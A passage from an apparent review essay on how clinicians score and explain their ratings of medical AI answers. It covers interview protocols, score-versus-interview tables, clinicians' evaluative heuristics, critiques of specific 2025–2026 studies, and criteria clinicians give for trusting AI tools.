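The interviewer should ask about specific answers, because general opinions about medical AI don't explain particular scores. Other people can check what clinicians say about a specific answer against its text. The answer can also remind clinicians of standards they didn't think to mention, as the prototype's reply did for the participant who wanted it to ask the child's age.

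An interviewer can discuss perhaps five or six answers in an hour. Answers on which raters disagreed widely are good candidates, because the interviewer can ask both high and low scorers about the same text.

Surprising scores are also useful, and researchers can find them with the arithmetic behind the ICC. A rater's expected score for an answer is the answer's average plus the rater's average, minus the overall average. If an answer averages 4.5, the rater averages 4.2 and the overall average is 4.0, her expected score is 4.7. If she gave it a 2, neither her general strictness nor the quality other raters saw in the answer can explain her score.

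A matched pair is two answers that are alike except in one respect that might matter. For example, both might warn a patient with kidney disease against a ketogenic diet, one in the first line and the other in the last. If a physician who objects to late warnings gives these answers a 5 and a 3, her scores support her objection, but two 4s would not. When the collected answers include no such pair, researchers can make one by editing an answer.

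Interviews that cover only disputed and surprising answers will make disagreement seem more common than it is, so one or two randomly chosen answers are worth including.

### A sample protocol

The following questions suit an interview held within a few days of scoring. The interviewer brings the patient's question, the AI's answer and the rubric, but hides the clinician's original score at first.

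1. "Please reread this answer. What stands out, and what safety score would you give it now?" The clinician can raise her own points before the interviewer suggests any. If the new score differs from the old one, her explanation may fit only the new one.
2. "Here is your original score. Which words, or which omission, affected it most?" This ties the reason to something in the text. "Why did you give it a 2?" is more likely to prompt a general defense of the score.
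3. "What is the smallest change that would have raised the score by one point?" *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) points out that a scoring system needs criteria that separate one score from another, as well as a list of good qualities.
4. "Who did you imagine reading this, and what did you expect them to do next?" Two raters may disagree because one pictured a nurse and the other a frightened patient.
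5. "Did you look anything up, or did you rely on what you already knew?" The answer helps to show whether a high score for accuracy reflects checking or only plausibility.
6. "Here is a similar answer that you scored differently. What made the difference?" This uses a matched pair.
7. "Another clinician gave this answer a 5. What might they have been thinking?" This comes late because it could influence everything said after it.
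8. "Did anything affect your judgment that the rubric had no place for?" This can reveal missing dimensions.

The interviewer repeats the first five questions for each answer and follows up when a reply is vague. If a physician says an answer "felt unsafe", the interviewer might ask what she feared would happen to the patient.

### Setting scores beside interviews

A joint display is a table that puts numerical results next to interview evidence on the same point. It is most useful with a column for evidence against each explanation, because researchers can easily find a quotation to support an explanation they already favor. Results from He and colleagues can fill the table below, although they did not publish one like it.

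| Score pattern | Possible explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against, or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: physicians judged 12 of 126 questions clinically invalid | The model invented medical connections | Physicians mentioned a false link between insulin and thyroxine | They called such errors occasional, and nobody matched their remarks to the 12 questions |
| Round 2: average appropriateness rose from 3.98 to 4.41 | The questions now focused on what physicians considered important | In interviews, physicians had stressed abnormal results and current diagnoses | The limit of 20 questions may have removed weak ones, and one physician's scores fell slightly |
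| Round 2: one physician judged 71% of questions valid, the others 97% and 98% | She had a stricter idea of a valid question | None, because the interviews came before these ratings | She may have noticed real errors that the others missed |
| Round 3: no physician's scores changed significantly | Little was left to improve | Two physicians already gave fairly high scores | The third still judged only 74% of questions valid |

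The table shows where another interview would have helped. In rounds 2 and 3, the three physicians' ICCs ranged from −0.30 to 0.30. (An estimated ICC can be negative when raters disagree with each other more than the items they rated differ.) Most of the unexplained disagreement involved the third physician, but the paper reports interviews only after round 1. Discussing ten of the questions she rejected with her might have shown whether she was catching errors or applying a different standard.

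### When scores and interviews conflict

Suppose a physician gives an answer 4 out of 5 for safety, though it warns a patient with kidney disease only in its last line, and later says that a late warning makes an answer dangerous. She may not have noticed how late the warning came until she reread the answer. She may have taken "safety" to mean that the answer contained no false statements. Or late warnings may matter less to her in practice than she believes.

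Researchers can tell these apart in several ways. Her new score, given before she saw the old one, shows whether her judgment has changed. Reading the rubric with her shows how she understood the word "safety". Her other scores show whether she generally marks down answers with late warnings. If she doesn't, researchers should not present late warnings as the reason for her scores, though they can still report that she thinks warnings should come first. They should also keep her original score and record any revision separately, so that the interviews don't change the data they are meant to explain.

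Sometimes the ratings and the interviews are both right because they concern different things. In the diabetes study, for example, ERNIE Bot's instructions could be the most concrete and still be risky to follow.

Scores are usually better evidence of how a clinician treats many answers, while interviews are usually better evidence of how she understood the task. A specific, slightly embarrassing remark made during scoring, like the EvalGen participant's admission of grading for consistency, deserves more weight than a general statement of principle made weeks later.

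### Whether interviews improve later scoring

A rubric informed by interviews is meant to help later raters, including AI judges, score better. The available evidence supports only the claim that detailed written standards can help AI judges. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes a test in which GPT-4o scored answers to medical questions from 0 to 3. With basic instructions, its scores differed from a human reviewer's by an average of 1.20 points. Adding examples scored by experts reduced the difference to 0.94, and scoring guidelines reduced it to 0.62. The review also describes a study of online counseling sessions in which detailed guidelines raised the correlation between AI and human ratings by about 24%. Interviews are one way to develop such guidelines, but neither result shows that they are better than other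 ways.

Raters can agree well using a rubric developed without interviews, as they did with VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. The rubric's developers drew on research, clinical guidelines, surveys and consultation meetings. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians used the rubric to rate 90 simulated conversations, with three rating each one. All six worked for Spring Health, the mental health company behind the study. On each of five dimensions, they rated the chatbot's behavior as best practice, suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, highly likely to cause harm, or not relevant.

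| Comparison | Krippendorff's alpha (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 (0.71–0.82) |
| GPT-4o with the clinicians' majority rating | 0.81 (0.75–0.87) |
| GPT-4o and the clinicians, all as individual raters | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The majority view of three people is more stable than one person's, so the 0.81 does not mean that GPT-4o agreed with clinicians better than they agreed with one another. In the last row, which is a fairer comparison, GPT-4o made almost no difference. The four AI judges that Bentley and colleagues tested were less good at finding the worst behavior, identifying between 77% and 85% of the cases that the clinicians' majority rated as highly likely to cause harm.

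In 63 of the 229 disagreements between clinicians, one clinician chose best practice and another chose high potential for harm. Interviewing both clinicians about those conversations might show which parts of the rubric they interpreted differently. The good overall agreement may be due as much to training as to the rubric, since the clinicians practiced together beforehand and received feedback during the study.

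Raters can even agree well on a rubric that an AI wrote. For *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), a language model devised six dimensions for judging the feedback that surgeons give trainees. Raters with clinical knowledge reached kappas of 0.60 to 0.70 on five of them. (Kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement.)

The Hyperscribe project allows a more direct comparison of clinicians' and AI-written rubrics. In a companion paper, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a rubric for each of the 823 cases. An AI judge then ranked the same notes using each clinician's rubric and the AI's. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, the rankings from two clinicians' rubrics agreed better with each other (median Kendall's tau of 0.47 to 0.57) than with the ranking from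 the AI's rubric (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, agreement was 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians' rubrics and 0.42 to 0.46 between clinicians' rubrics and the AI's. A clinician's rubric cost about $29.50, and an AI's about $0.02.

Part of the change came from the notes, so this result may make AI-written rubrics look like better value than they are. As Hyperscribe improved, most notes scored close to the maximum, which left smaller differences between notes for two clinicians' rubrics to agree on. Shah and colleagues also caution that two rubrics can rank notes identically while emphasizing different clinical concerns. For example, a rubric that rewards complete notes and one that rewards safe prescriptions may give the same ranking until a complete note contains a dangerous dose.

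The paper's evidence that the clinicians' rubrics work is partly circular. The AI judge scored the notes that clinicians had chosen as best much higher than those they had chosen as worst, with a median gap of 82.9%. But the team accepted a rubric only if the best note outscored the worst in all three scoring runs. Clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed this test. The gap would have been more informative if the team had measured it on notes not used to select the rubrics.

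None of these studies compared scoring with and without a rubric revised through interviews. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to documenting the use of AI judges, advises researchers who introduce new criteria to explain how they validated them. To validate interview-based criteria, a team could randomly assign new clinicians, and separate runs of an AI judge, to either the original rubric or the revised one. Both groups would score the same new answers, some with planted faults such as a late warning or a wrong dose. The team could then compare how many of these faults each group marked down and how closely the scores within each group agreed. Agreement alone would not be enough, because a rubric could lead all the raters to overlook the same fault.

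## The rules of thumb clinicians use to judge an answer

Clinicians who explain their scores in interviews often describe rules of thumb, or evaluative heuristics, that let them judge an output quickly without checking every statement in it. For example, a physician might look for a warning before reading anything else, or distrust any answer that recommends a new dose.

Heuristics are easy to confuse with rubric dimensions, cognitive biases and trust criteria. For example, a rubric may list source quality as a dimension to score without specifying how to judge it. A physician who marks down any answer that names no source is using a heuristic. If she regularly believes wrong answers because they have footnotes, she has a cognitive bias, a systematic error in judgment. If she would use a chatbot only if it cited national guidelines, that is a trust criterion, which concerns relying on the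 system in future rather than the quality of one answer.

A heuristic such as distrusting answers without sources is sound if those answers are wrong more often than others, and useless otherwise. Even a sound heuristic fails in some cases, and one that worked well for the chatbots of 2023 may work badly for later ones.

### The diabetes study's scores

In the diabetes study by Chen and colleagues, seven physicians scored answers from four systems and then gave interviews. Chen and colleagues write that the interviews brought out the physicians' "evaluative heuristics", but they do not list any. The seven rules below are therefore an interpretation of the physicians' remarks, and most are based on what one to three of them said.

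GPT-4-turbo had the highest average score, 103.07 of 120, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 97.51, ERNIE Bot with 88.36 and Kimi K2 with 86.46. GPT-4-turbo averaged 25.66 of 30 for accuracy and 25.62 for safety. DeepSeek-R1 did less well on clarity (16.53 of 20) and completeness (16.52) because its text was often accurate but disjointed, and Kimi K2 scored about a point lower on both. ERNIE Bot earned 86% of the available points for action orientation (17.14 of 20) but only 71% of those for the other dimensions combined. Its action orientation score may not have been the highest of the four, because Chen and colleagues also state that GPT-4-turbo led on every dimension.

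The type of question mattered too.

| Type of question | Average, of 120 | What physicians said in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 99.19 | Accurate and well structured, useful before an appointment |
| Diet | 96.53 | Good on general principles, vague about patients who also have kidney disease |
| Exercise | 96.39 | Sound general advice, but opinions differed on its warnings |
| Complications | 93.14 | Suitably cautious to some, alarmist to others |
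| Life and psychology | 92.07 | Practical tips for travel, formulaic replies to distress |
| Interpreting symptoms | 90.61 | Long lists of causes with no direction |
| Medication | 88.44 | Good on how drugs work, out of its depth on changing treatment |

The averages decline gradually, by about 11 points from factual knowledge to medication, where the average of 88.44 is still 74% of the maximum. In the interviews, physicians distinguished much more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable uses. One was happy for patients to bring AI printouts to the clinic but could not accept AI telling a patient to adjust an insulin dose. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that AI was slightly worse at medication questions, and miss that some physicians did not want it to answer certain medication questions.

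### Weaknesses in the study

The scores are hard to interpret because the rubric gives each dimension a one-line definition and a maximum score, but does not describe what any particular score means. One physician might start at 30 for safety and deduct points for faults, while another might treat 15 as average.

Chen and colleagues also report no ICC or other measure of agreement, although seven physicians scored every answer. High average scores do not replace such a measure. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, clinicians approved of the clarity of 79% of AI answers and the empathy of 72%, but they did not agree about which answers were better on either dimension (ICCs of −0.180 and −0.175).

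One statistic in the diabetes study does bear on how closely the physicians agreed. Chen and colleagues compared the systems using a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which measures the gaps between systems relative to the physicians' disagreement about those gaps. The result was very large, F(3,18) = 2315.46. The 18 suggests that the test used one average per physician for each system. If so, the published averages imply that the physicians' disagreement about the gaps was typically about 0.4 points out of 120, which would be extraordinarily close agreement. With so little disagreement, the 1.90-point gap between ERNIE Bot and Kimi K2 would easily have been statistically significant, yet the study reported that the two did not reliably differ. At least one of these results is therefore probably wrong.

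The description of GPT-4-turbo as the most consistent system is also doubtful, because its scores had the largest standard deviation (a measure of spread), at 7.61. DeepSeek-R1 had 7.18 and Kimi K2 had 6.35. ERNIE Bot, which Chen and colleagues call unstable, had the smallest, at 5.95.

The paper is also inconsistent about who took part. The introduction mentions 35 patients, but the methods section and the table of participants list 21. One passage gives the number of raters as five. The text puts four physicians in urban areas and three in rural ones, while the table lists five and two. The introduction and the list of limitations describe all seven as endocrinologists, but the table includes a cardiologist and a specialist in rehabilitation. Their specialties matter for the interviews because these two physicians made many of the most useful remarks. For example, the cardiologist raised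 the problem with ketogenic diets. She may have been especially alert to patients with several illnesses, and endocrinologists might have had other priorities.

### Warnings, prohibitions and doses

Several physicians looked for warnings that were missing or easy to overlook. One complained that an answer about hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, "missed basic life-saving steps." Checking the warnings first makes sense because some faults are far more dangerous than others. Severe hypoglycemia can kill a patient, while a muddled explanation of insulin resistance may waste their time. The check is also quick, since a physician who knows a patient's illnesses usually knows which warning to expect.

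The rule misleads when a clinician treats every extra warning as an improvement. There is always another rare danger to mention, and unwanted warnings can do harm. Burns, Shephard and colleagues (2025) studied this harm in *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians' understanding of risk and uncertainty*, though not with AI text. Nine general practitioners in Cornwall thought aloud about three invented patients who seemed at low risk. The interviewer then introduced an alarming result that the doctor had not requested, such as a positive blood test for clots. Dealing with it took over the consultation. One doctor said the result changed how the consultation felt even though it had not changed the likely diagnosis. Fear sometimes pushed doctors toward unnecessary tests or referrals. Patients know less than doctors, so they are less able to dismiss a chatbot's warnings. One of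 the diabetes physicians criticized answers about complications as alarmist because they did not convey that complications can be prevented and managed.

A second rule is to distrust a balanced answer when the patient should be told not to do something. The cardiologist applied it to an AI's list of the pros and cons of ketogenic diets. "That kind of neutrality could mislead high-risk users," she said. A patient may reasonably take such a list to mean that either choice is acceptable.

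Sometimes, though, the choice is open or the prohibition has exceptions. Another physician wanted AI to state firmly that patients must stop metformin before a scan with contrast dye. Many guidelines make this depend on the patient's kidney function, so a flat prohibition would be wrong for some people.

Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) found in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* that clinicians also dislike hedging when they use AI for their own decisions. Twelve American clinicians thought aloud while they worked through two complicated hospital cases with a language model. When the model ranked diagnoses from "most likely" to "rare but possible", one clinician asked, "Okay, but which one would you actually do?" Another, looking at a design that displayed percentages, said, "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence." But the researchers had deliberately chosen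 cases with competing options. In one, several antibiotics were defensible but differed in effectiveness and risk to the patient's kidneys. A single confident recommendation would have been easier to use, but it would have hidden that trade-off.

Some of the diabetes physicians think AI should stop when a question turns to changing a dose. One said, "AI sees a single data point; physicians see a multi-dimensional picture." The right dose depends on other illnesses, other drugs and recent readings, and a chatbot does not have most of this information.

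A physician can apply this rule quickly because she only has to recognize the topic, but for the same reason she may mark down a correct answer. A patient who is vomiting and cannot eat needs to know soon what to do about tonight's insulin, and other patients want help understanding their doctor's written instructions for adjusting their own doses. The physicians also criticized answers that told patients to consult a doctor about dosage without explaining why. If they applied the rule while scoring, the low average for medication questions may partly reflect the topic rather than the quality of the answers, and the study cannot separate the two.

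### Instructions and lists

Testing blood sugar four times a day is good advice for many patients, but one physician objected that AI would not add that a patient who feels dizzy should test immediately, even if no test is due. On this view, any instruction needs conditions (who should follow it and when) and escalation signs (symptoms that call for further action or medical help). ERNIE Bot's direct instructions, for instance, sometimes lacked a warning for patients with retinopathy, the eye damage that diabetes can cause. Patients usually lack the training that lets physicians fill in such gaps themselves.

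A rater who uses this rule may accept "See a doctor if you have concerns" as an escalation sign, even though it names no symptom. She may also demand too many conditions. Advice to inject insulin in a different place each time needs few, and a paragraph of exceptions might discourage the patient from following it.

The physicians disagreed even about whether the answers included the conditions. One said that AI's exercise advice included warnings about eye and nerve damage, and was "more cautious than some doctors." Another said that it often missed crucial warnings for patients with eye or heart problems. They may have had different answers in mind, or one may have generalized from a memorable case. Chen and colleagues do not link either remark to a particular answer, so readers cannot check these explanations.

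Physicians also judged whether an answer set priorities. Two described accurate lists that would not have helped a patient decide what to do first. One said that when a patient reports constant fatigue, AI lists everything from poor glucose control to thyroid disorders, which "just adds confusion." The other noted that AI had correctly named two causes of high morning blood sugar, the dawn phenomenon (a natural rise before waking) and the Somogyi effect (a rebound from low blood sugar overnight), but had not suggested a test at 3 a.m., which helps to tell them apart.

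A clinician in Rahdari and colleagues' study made a similar complaint about an emergency case. The model had presented an assessment of the patient's circulation as a step, when it "should have said, like, put oxygen on his face."

Requiring an AI to prioritize can backfire when it has too little information to do so. A one-line message about fatigue isn't enough to distinguish high blood sugar from thyroid disease, and a patient who sees blood sugar at the top of the list may never ask for a thyroid test. The chatbot would do better to ask for more context first, as Degachi and colleagues' participants wanted.

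### Sources

One diabetes physician said, "I need to know where the information is coming from," and wanted to distinguish a national guideline from a journal article or a user forum. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (Super, Bawa and Asan, 2026) reports the same habit among primary care physicians, based on interviews with eight in the Netherlands and seven in the United States who had all used language models in their practice. One Dutch physician preferred Perplexity, an AI search tool, because it displays its sources, and became suspicious when it cited a website he considered unreliable. Dutch physicians also asked for Dutch standards in their questions, because much of the models' training material is American. Asking about sources can therefore show whether advice fits the local health system as well as whether it is reliable.

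Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how well physicians use sources. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. The physicians then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

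Apparent support from a source was a useful sign that an answer was correct. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when the majority saw support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But apparent support also influenced physicians when CORA was wrong.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
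|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a source seemed to support CORA, physicians gained 93 correct answers by switching and lost 15. When no source seemed to support it, they kept 23 correct answers by being cautious but missed 33 corrections from CORA. Even without apparent support, CORA was right in 50 of these disagreements and the physician in 25, so distrusting unsupported answers was less helpful than it probably felt.

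CORA was wrong and the physician right in only 48 cases, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers seemed supported. A difficult question might both cause CORA to err and make a misleading source more persuasive. Still, these physicians looked at the sources and accepted some wrong answers anyway. Asking where information came from does not help much if the clinician misreads the source or if the source is wrong for the case.

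### Fluent writing

One diabetes physician warned that an AI answer might "sound professional" but omit the context that would make it safe. Chen and colleagues call this a "fluency illusion". Clumsy or confused sentences can be a sign that a human writer does not understand the subject, but language models write smoothly about almost anything, so smoothness is poor evidence that their content is right.

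Super and colleagues' physicians disagreed about whether to trust an answer because it looks right. One remained "a little bit paranoid" because a model can give an answer that looks correct but isn't. Another went by gut feeling: "It looks right. I can use this one." She also stressed the need to be sharp and think critically, so her gut feeling may have been a quick response to the medical content, but if it was partly a response to the style, she was making the mistake the first physician feared.

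Raters can discount fluency too much, because clear writing is valuable to patients. A diabetes physician praised AI for comparing insulin and its receptor to a key and a lock, and the rubric rightly awarded up to 20 points for clarity. Raters who distrust polish may also mark down answers just because they recognize them as AI-written, which Guo and colleagues' specialists could usually do.

### Judging a true answer with a late warning

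The difference between scoring dimensions and using heuristics is easiest to see in a full example. Take the invented patient with diabetes and kidney disease again. She asks whether a ketogenic diet would lower her blood sugar, and receives this answer:

> A ketogenic diet replaces most carbohydrate with fat. Some people with type 2 diabetes lose weight and lower their blood sugar on it, while others find it hard to keep up. Meals often include eggs, fish, cheese, nuts and leafy vegetables. People on the diet usually eat less than 50 grams of carbohydrate a day. People who take insulin may need a lower dose when they eat less carbohydrate. Doctors usually advise people with kidney disease to avoid ketogenic diets.

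Every sentence is true. A physician using Chen and colleagues' rubric could defend these scores:

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29 of 30 | No false statements |
| Safety | 24 of 30 | Includes the warning, though late |
| Clarity | 19 of 20 | Short sentences and everyday words |
| Integrity (completeness) | 16 of 20 | Covers benefits, drawbacks and kidney disease, but no alternatives |
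| Action orientation | 15 of 20 | Names foods and a carbohydrate limit |
| Total | 103 of 120 | |

The total is almost exactly GPT-4-turbo's average. Judged by the heuristics, the answer does much worse:

- **Warning:** The only sentence that settles the patient's question comes last, after she has read what to eat.
- **Even-handedness:** The second sentence presents the diet as a matter of preference, which it is not for her.
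- **Dosage:** The answer links the diet to a lower insulin dose without adding that she should speak to her doctor before changing it.
- **Conditions and escalation signs:** She learns the usual carbohydrate limit, but not how to recognize low blood sugar or when to get help.
- **Priorities:** The foods appear in no useful order, and nothing marks out cheese and nuts, which are high in phosphorus and which many people with kidney disease have to limit.
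- **Sources:** "Doctors usually advise" does not identify a guideline.
- **Fluency:** The calm, tidy style gives her no reason to stop and ask whether the diet is dangerous for her.

A stricter physician might give the answer only 10 of 30 for safety. The total would then be 89, still above the averages of ERNIE Bot and Kimi K2. Because the rubric adds up the scores for each dimension, good writing and accurate facts can make up for a serious safety fault. Many rules of thumb do not allow this trade-off. For example, a psychiatrist who first checks whether an answer could hurt someone may reject one that could, whatever its other merits.

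Moving the last sentence to the beginning would fix the most serious fault without changing any facts. Satisfying all seven rules would be harder, because the answer would need a dosage warning, symptoms to watch for, a source and advice about particular foods, which could easily triple its length. Each addition is reasonable, but together they could bury the warning again. A physician who applies the rules one at a time might therefore ask for changes that make the whole answer worse.

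### Which rules recur

The interviews by Chen, Rahdari, Super and their colleagues allow a rough comparison. A dash means that the published account has no clear example. The clinicians may still have used the rule, since the interviewers asked about different things.

| Rule | Chen and colleagues: answers for patients | Rahdari and colleagues: help with hospital cases | Super and colleagues: use in primary care |
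|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a missing or buried warning | Yes | — | — |
| Distrust even-handedness | Yes | Similar: clinicians wanted one clear choice | — |
| Stop at dosage changes | Yes | No: clinicians looked up doses | No: some used AI for dose calculations |
| Require conditions and escalation signs | Yes | — | — |
| Ask whether a list has priorities | Yes | Yes | — |
| Ask about sources | Yes | Yes, from one skeptical clinician | Yes |
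| Discount fluency | Yes | — | Yes, from some |

Only the question about sources appears in all three studies. Attitudes to dosage probably differ because of who reads the answer. A hospital doctor who looks up a dose can check it against the patient's kidney function, whereas the diabetes physicians were imagining a patient reading the advice alone. This could also explain why the rules about warnings and escalation signs are clearest where the reader is a patient.

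*Do I Trust the AI?* gives some support to the general view that correct facts are not enough. In that study, 37 physicians scored and ranked analyses of nine clinical cases, some written by language models and some by other physicians. The physicians saw models with better results on standard medical tests as more capable, but the gains became smaller as test results improved. Perhaps physicians pay more attention to other qualities once most of the facts are right. The scores may also have had less room to rise near the top of the scale.

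Rahdari and colleagues found a heuristic that the diabetes physicians did not mention, which was to search for one confirming detail and then stop reading. Clinicians scanned selectively in about 70% of the encounters. One was "just looking for the part" that would confirm her plan was acceptable. This saves time for an expert whose plan is sound, but if the plan is wrong, she may stop at a sentence that seems to confirm it and miss the correction further on.

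Clinicians read more critically in the second phase, when the researchers changed the task. Five clinicians had to write a note to a specialist, summarizing the case and their question, and use it as the prompt. They then checked whether the model had identified the main problem and whether its steps were in a sensible order. The cases were the same, but different people took part in each phase, so the change of task may not be the whole explanation. If it did make the difference, a clinician asked to score a complete answer may notice a warning near the end that she would miss while looking up a dose at work.

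## What clinicians say would make them trust a system

In interviews, clinicians also describe the conditions a system must meet before they would rely on it. Interviewers collect these trust criteria because hospitals and developers want to know what would persuade clinicians to use a tool. But clinicians may not act on the criteria they sincerely describe, and a system that meets them may still give bad advice.

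### Trust, trustworthiness, acceptance and reliance

Trust is an attitude. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition of trust, the expectation that something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. A system's trustworthiness consists of the features that make it deserve trust, such as accuracy. Acceptance means agreeing to have the system in one's work, and reliance means acting on its output.

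Any of the four can occur without the other three. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI tool that recommends insulin doses.

- **Trust alone:** A physician sees a demonstration and believes the tool would help her patients. In fact its doses are often wrong. She votes against buying it because of the price, and never uses it.
- **Trustworthiness alone:** The doses are right for nearly all the hospital's patients, but the physicians doubt this, reject the tool and go on calculating doses themselves.
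- **Acceptance alone:** The physicians agree to install an unreliable tool because an insurer requires one. They distrust it and ignore its doses.
- **Reliance alone:** A doctor opposed buying the tool and distrusts it, with good reason. At three in the morning, with eight patients waiting, he prescribes the dose it recommends.

Reliance is appropriate when a clinician follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice, so more trust is not always better. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, experts agreed that people should promote only warranted trust, meaning trust with good grounds. They also tied trust to a specific task, so a physician might trust a chatbot to explain how insulin works but not to set a dose.

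When researchers interview clinicians about trust criteria, they ask about trust and future acceptance. They need to observe what clinicians do to learn how much they rely on a system, and test the system itself to learn whether it is trustworthy.

### Three interview studies

Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*, conducted 40 interviews with patients and physicians about an algorithm that predicts survival with a left ventricular assist device, a pump implanted to support a failing heart. Both groups cared mainly about whether the estimates were accurate and valid. To judge this, they were more interested in where the training data came from and whether it was relevant than in how the algorithm worked. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues therefore distinguish "source" explainability, which concerns the data, from "functional" explainability,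 which concerns the computation. A physician given only a diagram of the algorithm, for example, may still not know how many patients in the data were over 70. Endorsements and personal experience also affected trust, but less.

Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, interviewed 20 adolescents, 20 caregivers, 20 clinicians and 20 developers. Computer perception tools infer a person's symptoms or mental state from phone and wearable data such as movement, location and tone of voice. The interviews lasted about 45 minutes and covered the tools' possible benefits and risks, with some questions about trust. Rai and colleagues grouped the answers into five criteria for trust.

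| Criterion | Specific condition | Clinicians, of 20 | All participants, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with existing knowledge | Fits the person's own beliefs and experience | 6 | 17 |
| | Fits other sources the person trusts | 8 | 22 |
| Rigorous development | Extensive, representative training data | 5 | 13 |
| | Evidence of accuracy and validation | 7 | 19 |
| Explainability | Shows which variables affected the output | 1 | 7 |
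| | Has clear criteria for classifying patients | 6 | 11 |
| Allowance for complexity | Can handle complicated illness | 5 | 10 |
| | Allows for differences in patients' symptoms | 0 | 3 |
| Supporting role | Supports clinicians' judgment and does not replace it | 5 | 12 |

Rai and colleagues call the five criteria "prerequisites for trust", but no more than eight of the 20 clinicians mentioned any one of them. People who did not mention a criterion may still have cared about it, since the interviews covered many other topics. The counts are also rough, because the paper's table shows no adolescents asking for AI to have only a supporting role, yet the paper quotes two making that point.

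The most troubling criterion is agreement with what people already believe. Developers build computer perception tools partly to detect patterns that clinicians miss, and a psychiatrist who follows such a tool only when it agrees with her will never change a decision because of it. Agreement can still be a sensible check on a new tool, because an output that contradicts everything else known about a patient is often wrong.

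*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at an online clinic in Denmark that treats depression, social phobia, panic disorder and specific phobias. Psychologists there screen applicants' questionnaires before interviewing them. The researchers' model uses the questionnaire answers to estimate which of the four treatments suits each applicant, and shows its uncertainty as the width of a shape on a graph. Five of the nine psychologists on the screening team thought aloud while using the model on four invented patients, and answered questions about trust.

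The clinicians were willing to trust the model to send clear cases on to an interview, provided it took suicide risk into account, but not to make diagnoses or turn anyone away. One psychologist had fewer ethical doubts "as long as it confirms and does not reject." All five thought the model was seriously limited because it could not read what applicants had written in their own words. Another psychologist explained that even a wrong "yes" can be hard on applicants, who may open up for an hour and then hear that the clinic cannot help, for a reason already stated in the application.

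The researchers did not show the psychologists any evidence of the model's validity, and several said they would want it. Without it, they judged the model largely by whether it agreed with them. One trusted it more for this reason but acknowledged, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well." Agreement was likely because Kelly and colleagues had trained the model to reproduce the treatment choices of the clinic's own psychologists. Its balanced accuracy of 0.79, an average over the four treatments, measures how often it matched those choices, not how often patients recovered.

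The heart-device algorithm estimates survival, computer perception tools make inferences about symptoms or behavior, and the Danish model gives a probability for each treatment. None of these systems writes text, so clinicians' criteria for trusting them may need adapting for chatbots. A physician can ask whether a survival predictor was accurate for 200 patients like hers, but a chatbot answers many kinds of questions, and good results on one kind may not carry over to another. Some concerns recur with language models. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, physicians' skepticism about AI-written diagnostic reasoning often arose because they could not see how the model had obtained its evidence. One physician in the diabetes study would accept AI drafts about medication only if a doctor reviewed them.

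### What evidence each criterion calls for

Some criteria concern performance, which a test can check. Others concern the process behind an output, or who is responsible for what happens next.

| Criterion | Concerns | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for similar patients | Performance | A test on recent patients from the clinician's own hospital |
| Honest statements of uncertainty | Performance | A comparison of stated probabilities with actual outcomes |
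| Relevant training data | Process | A description of the patients and records in the data |
| Sources and visible reasoning | Process | A check that the sources exist and support the answer |
| Review by a clinician | Responsibility | Rules about who reviews outputs, and enough time to do it |
| Clear liability for harm | Responsibility | Laws, contracts and insurance policies |

A test of accuracy has to report results for each relevant group of patients. Suppose a tool is right for 95% of 900 patients from one group and 60% of 100 patients from another. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, which would mislead a physician who mostly treats the second group.

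To test stated uncertainty, researchers can take all the patients to whom the heart-device algorithm gave an 80% chance of surviving a year and check whether about 80% of them did. But an algorithm that gave every patient the average survival rate could pass this test without helping anyone choose a treatment. A useful algorithm must also give higher chances to the patients who are more likely to survive. Chatbots are harder to test because testers must also decide what probability a word such as "likely" represents.

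Evidence about process, such as citations and visible reasoning, is less direct. A clinician can check whether a cited guideline exists and supports the answer. But Chanda and colleagues found with dermatology questions that clinicians may accept a wrong answer because a source seems to support it. Visible reasoning has a similar weakness, since a language model can write a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

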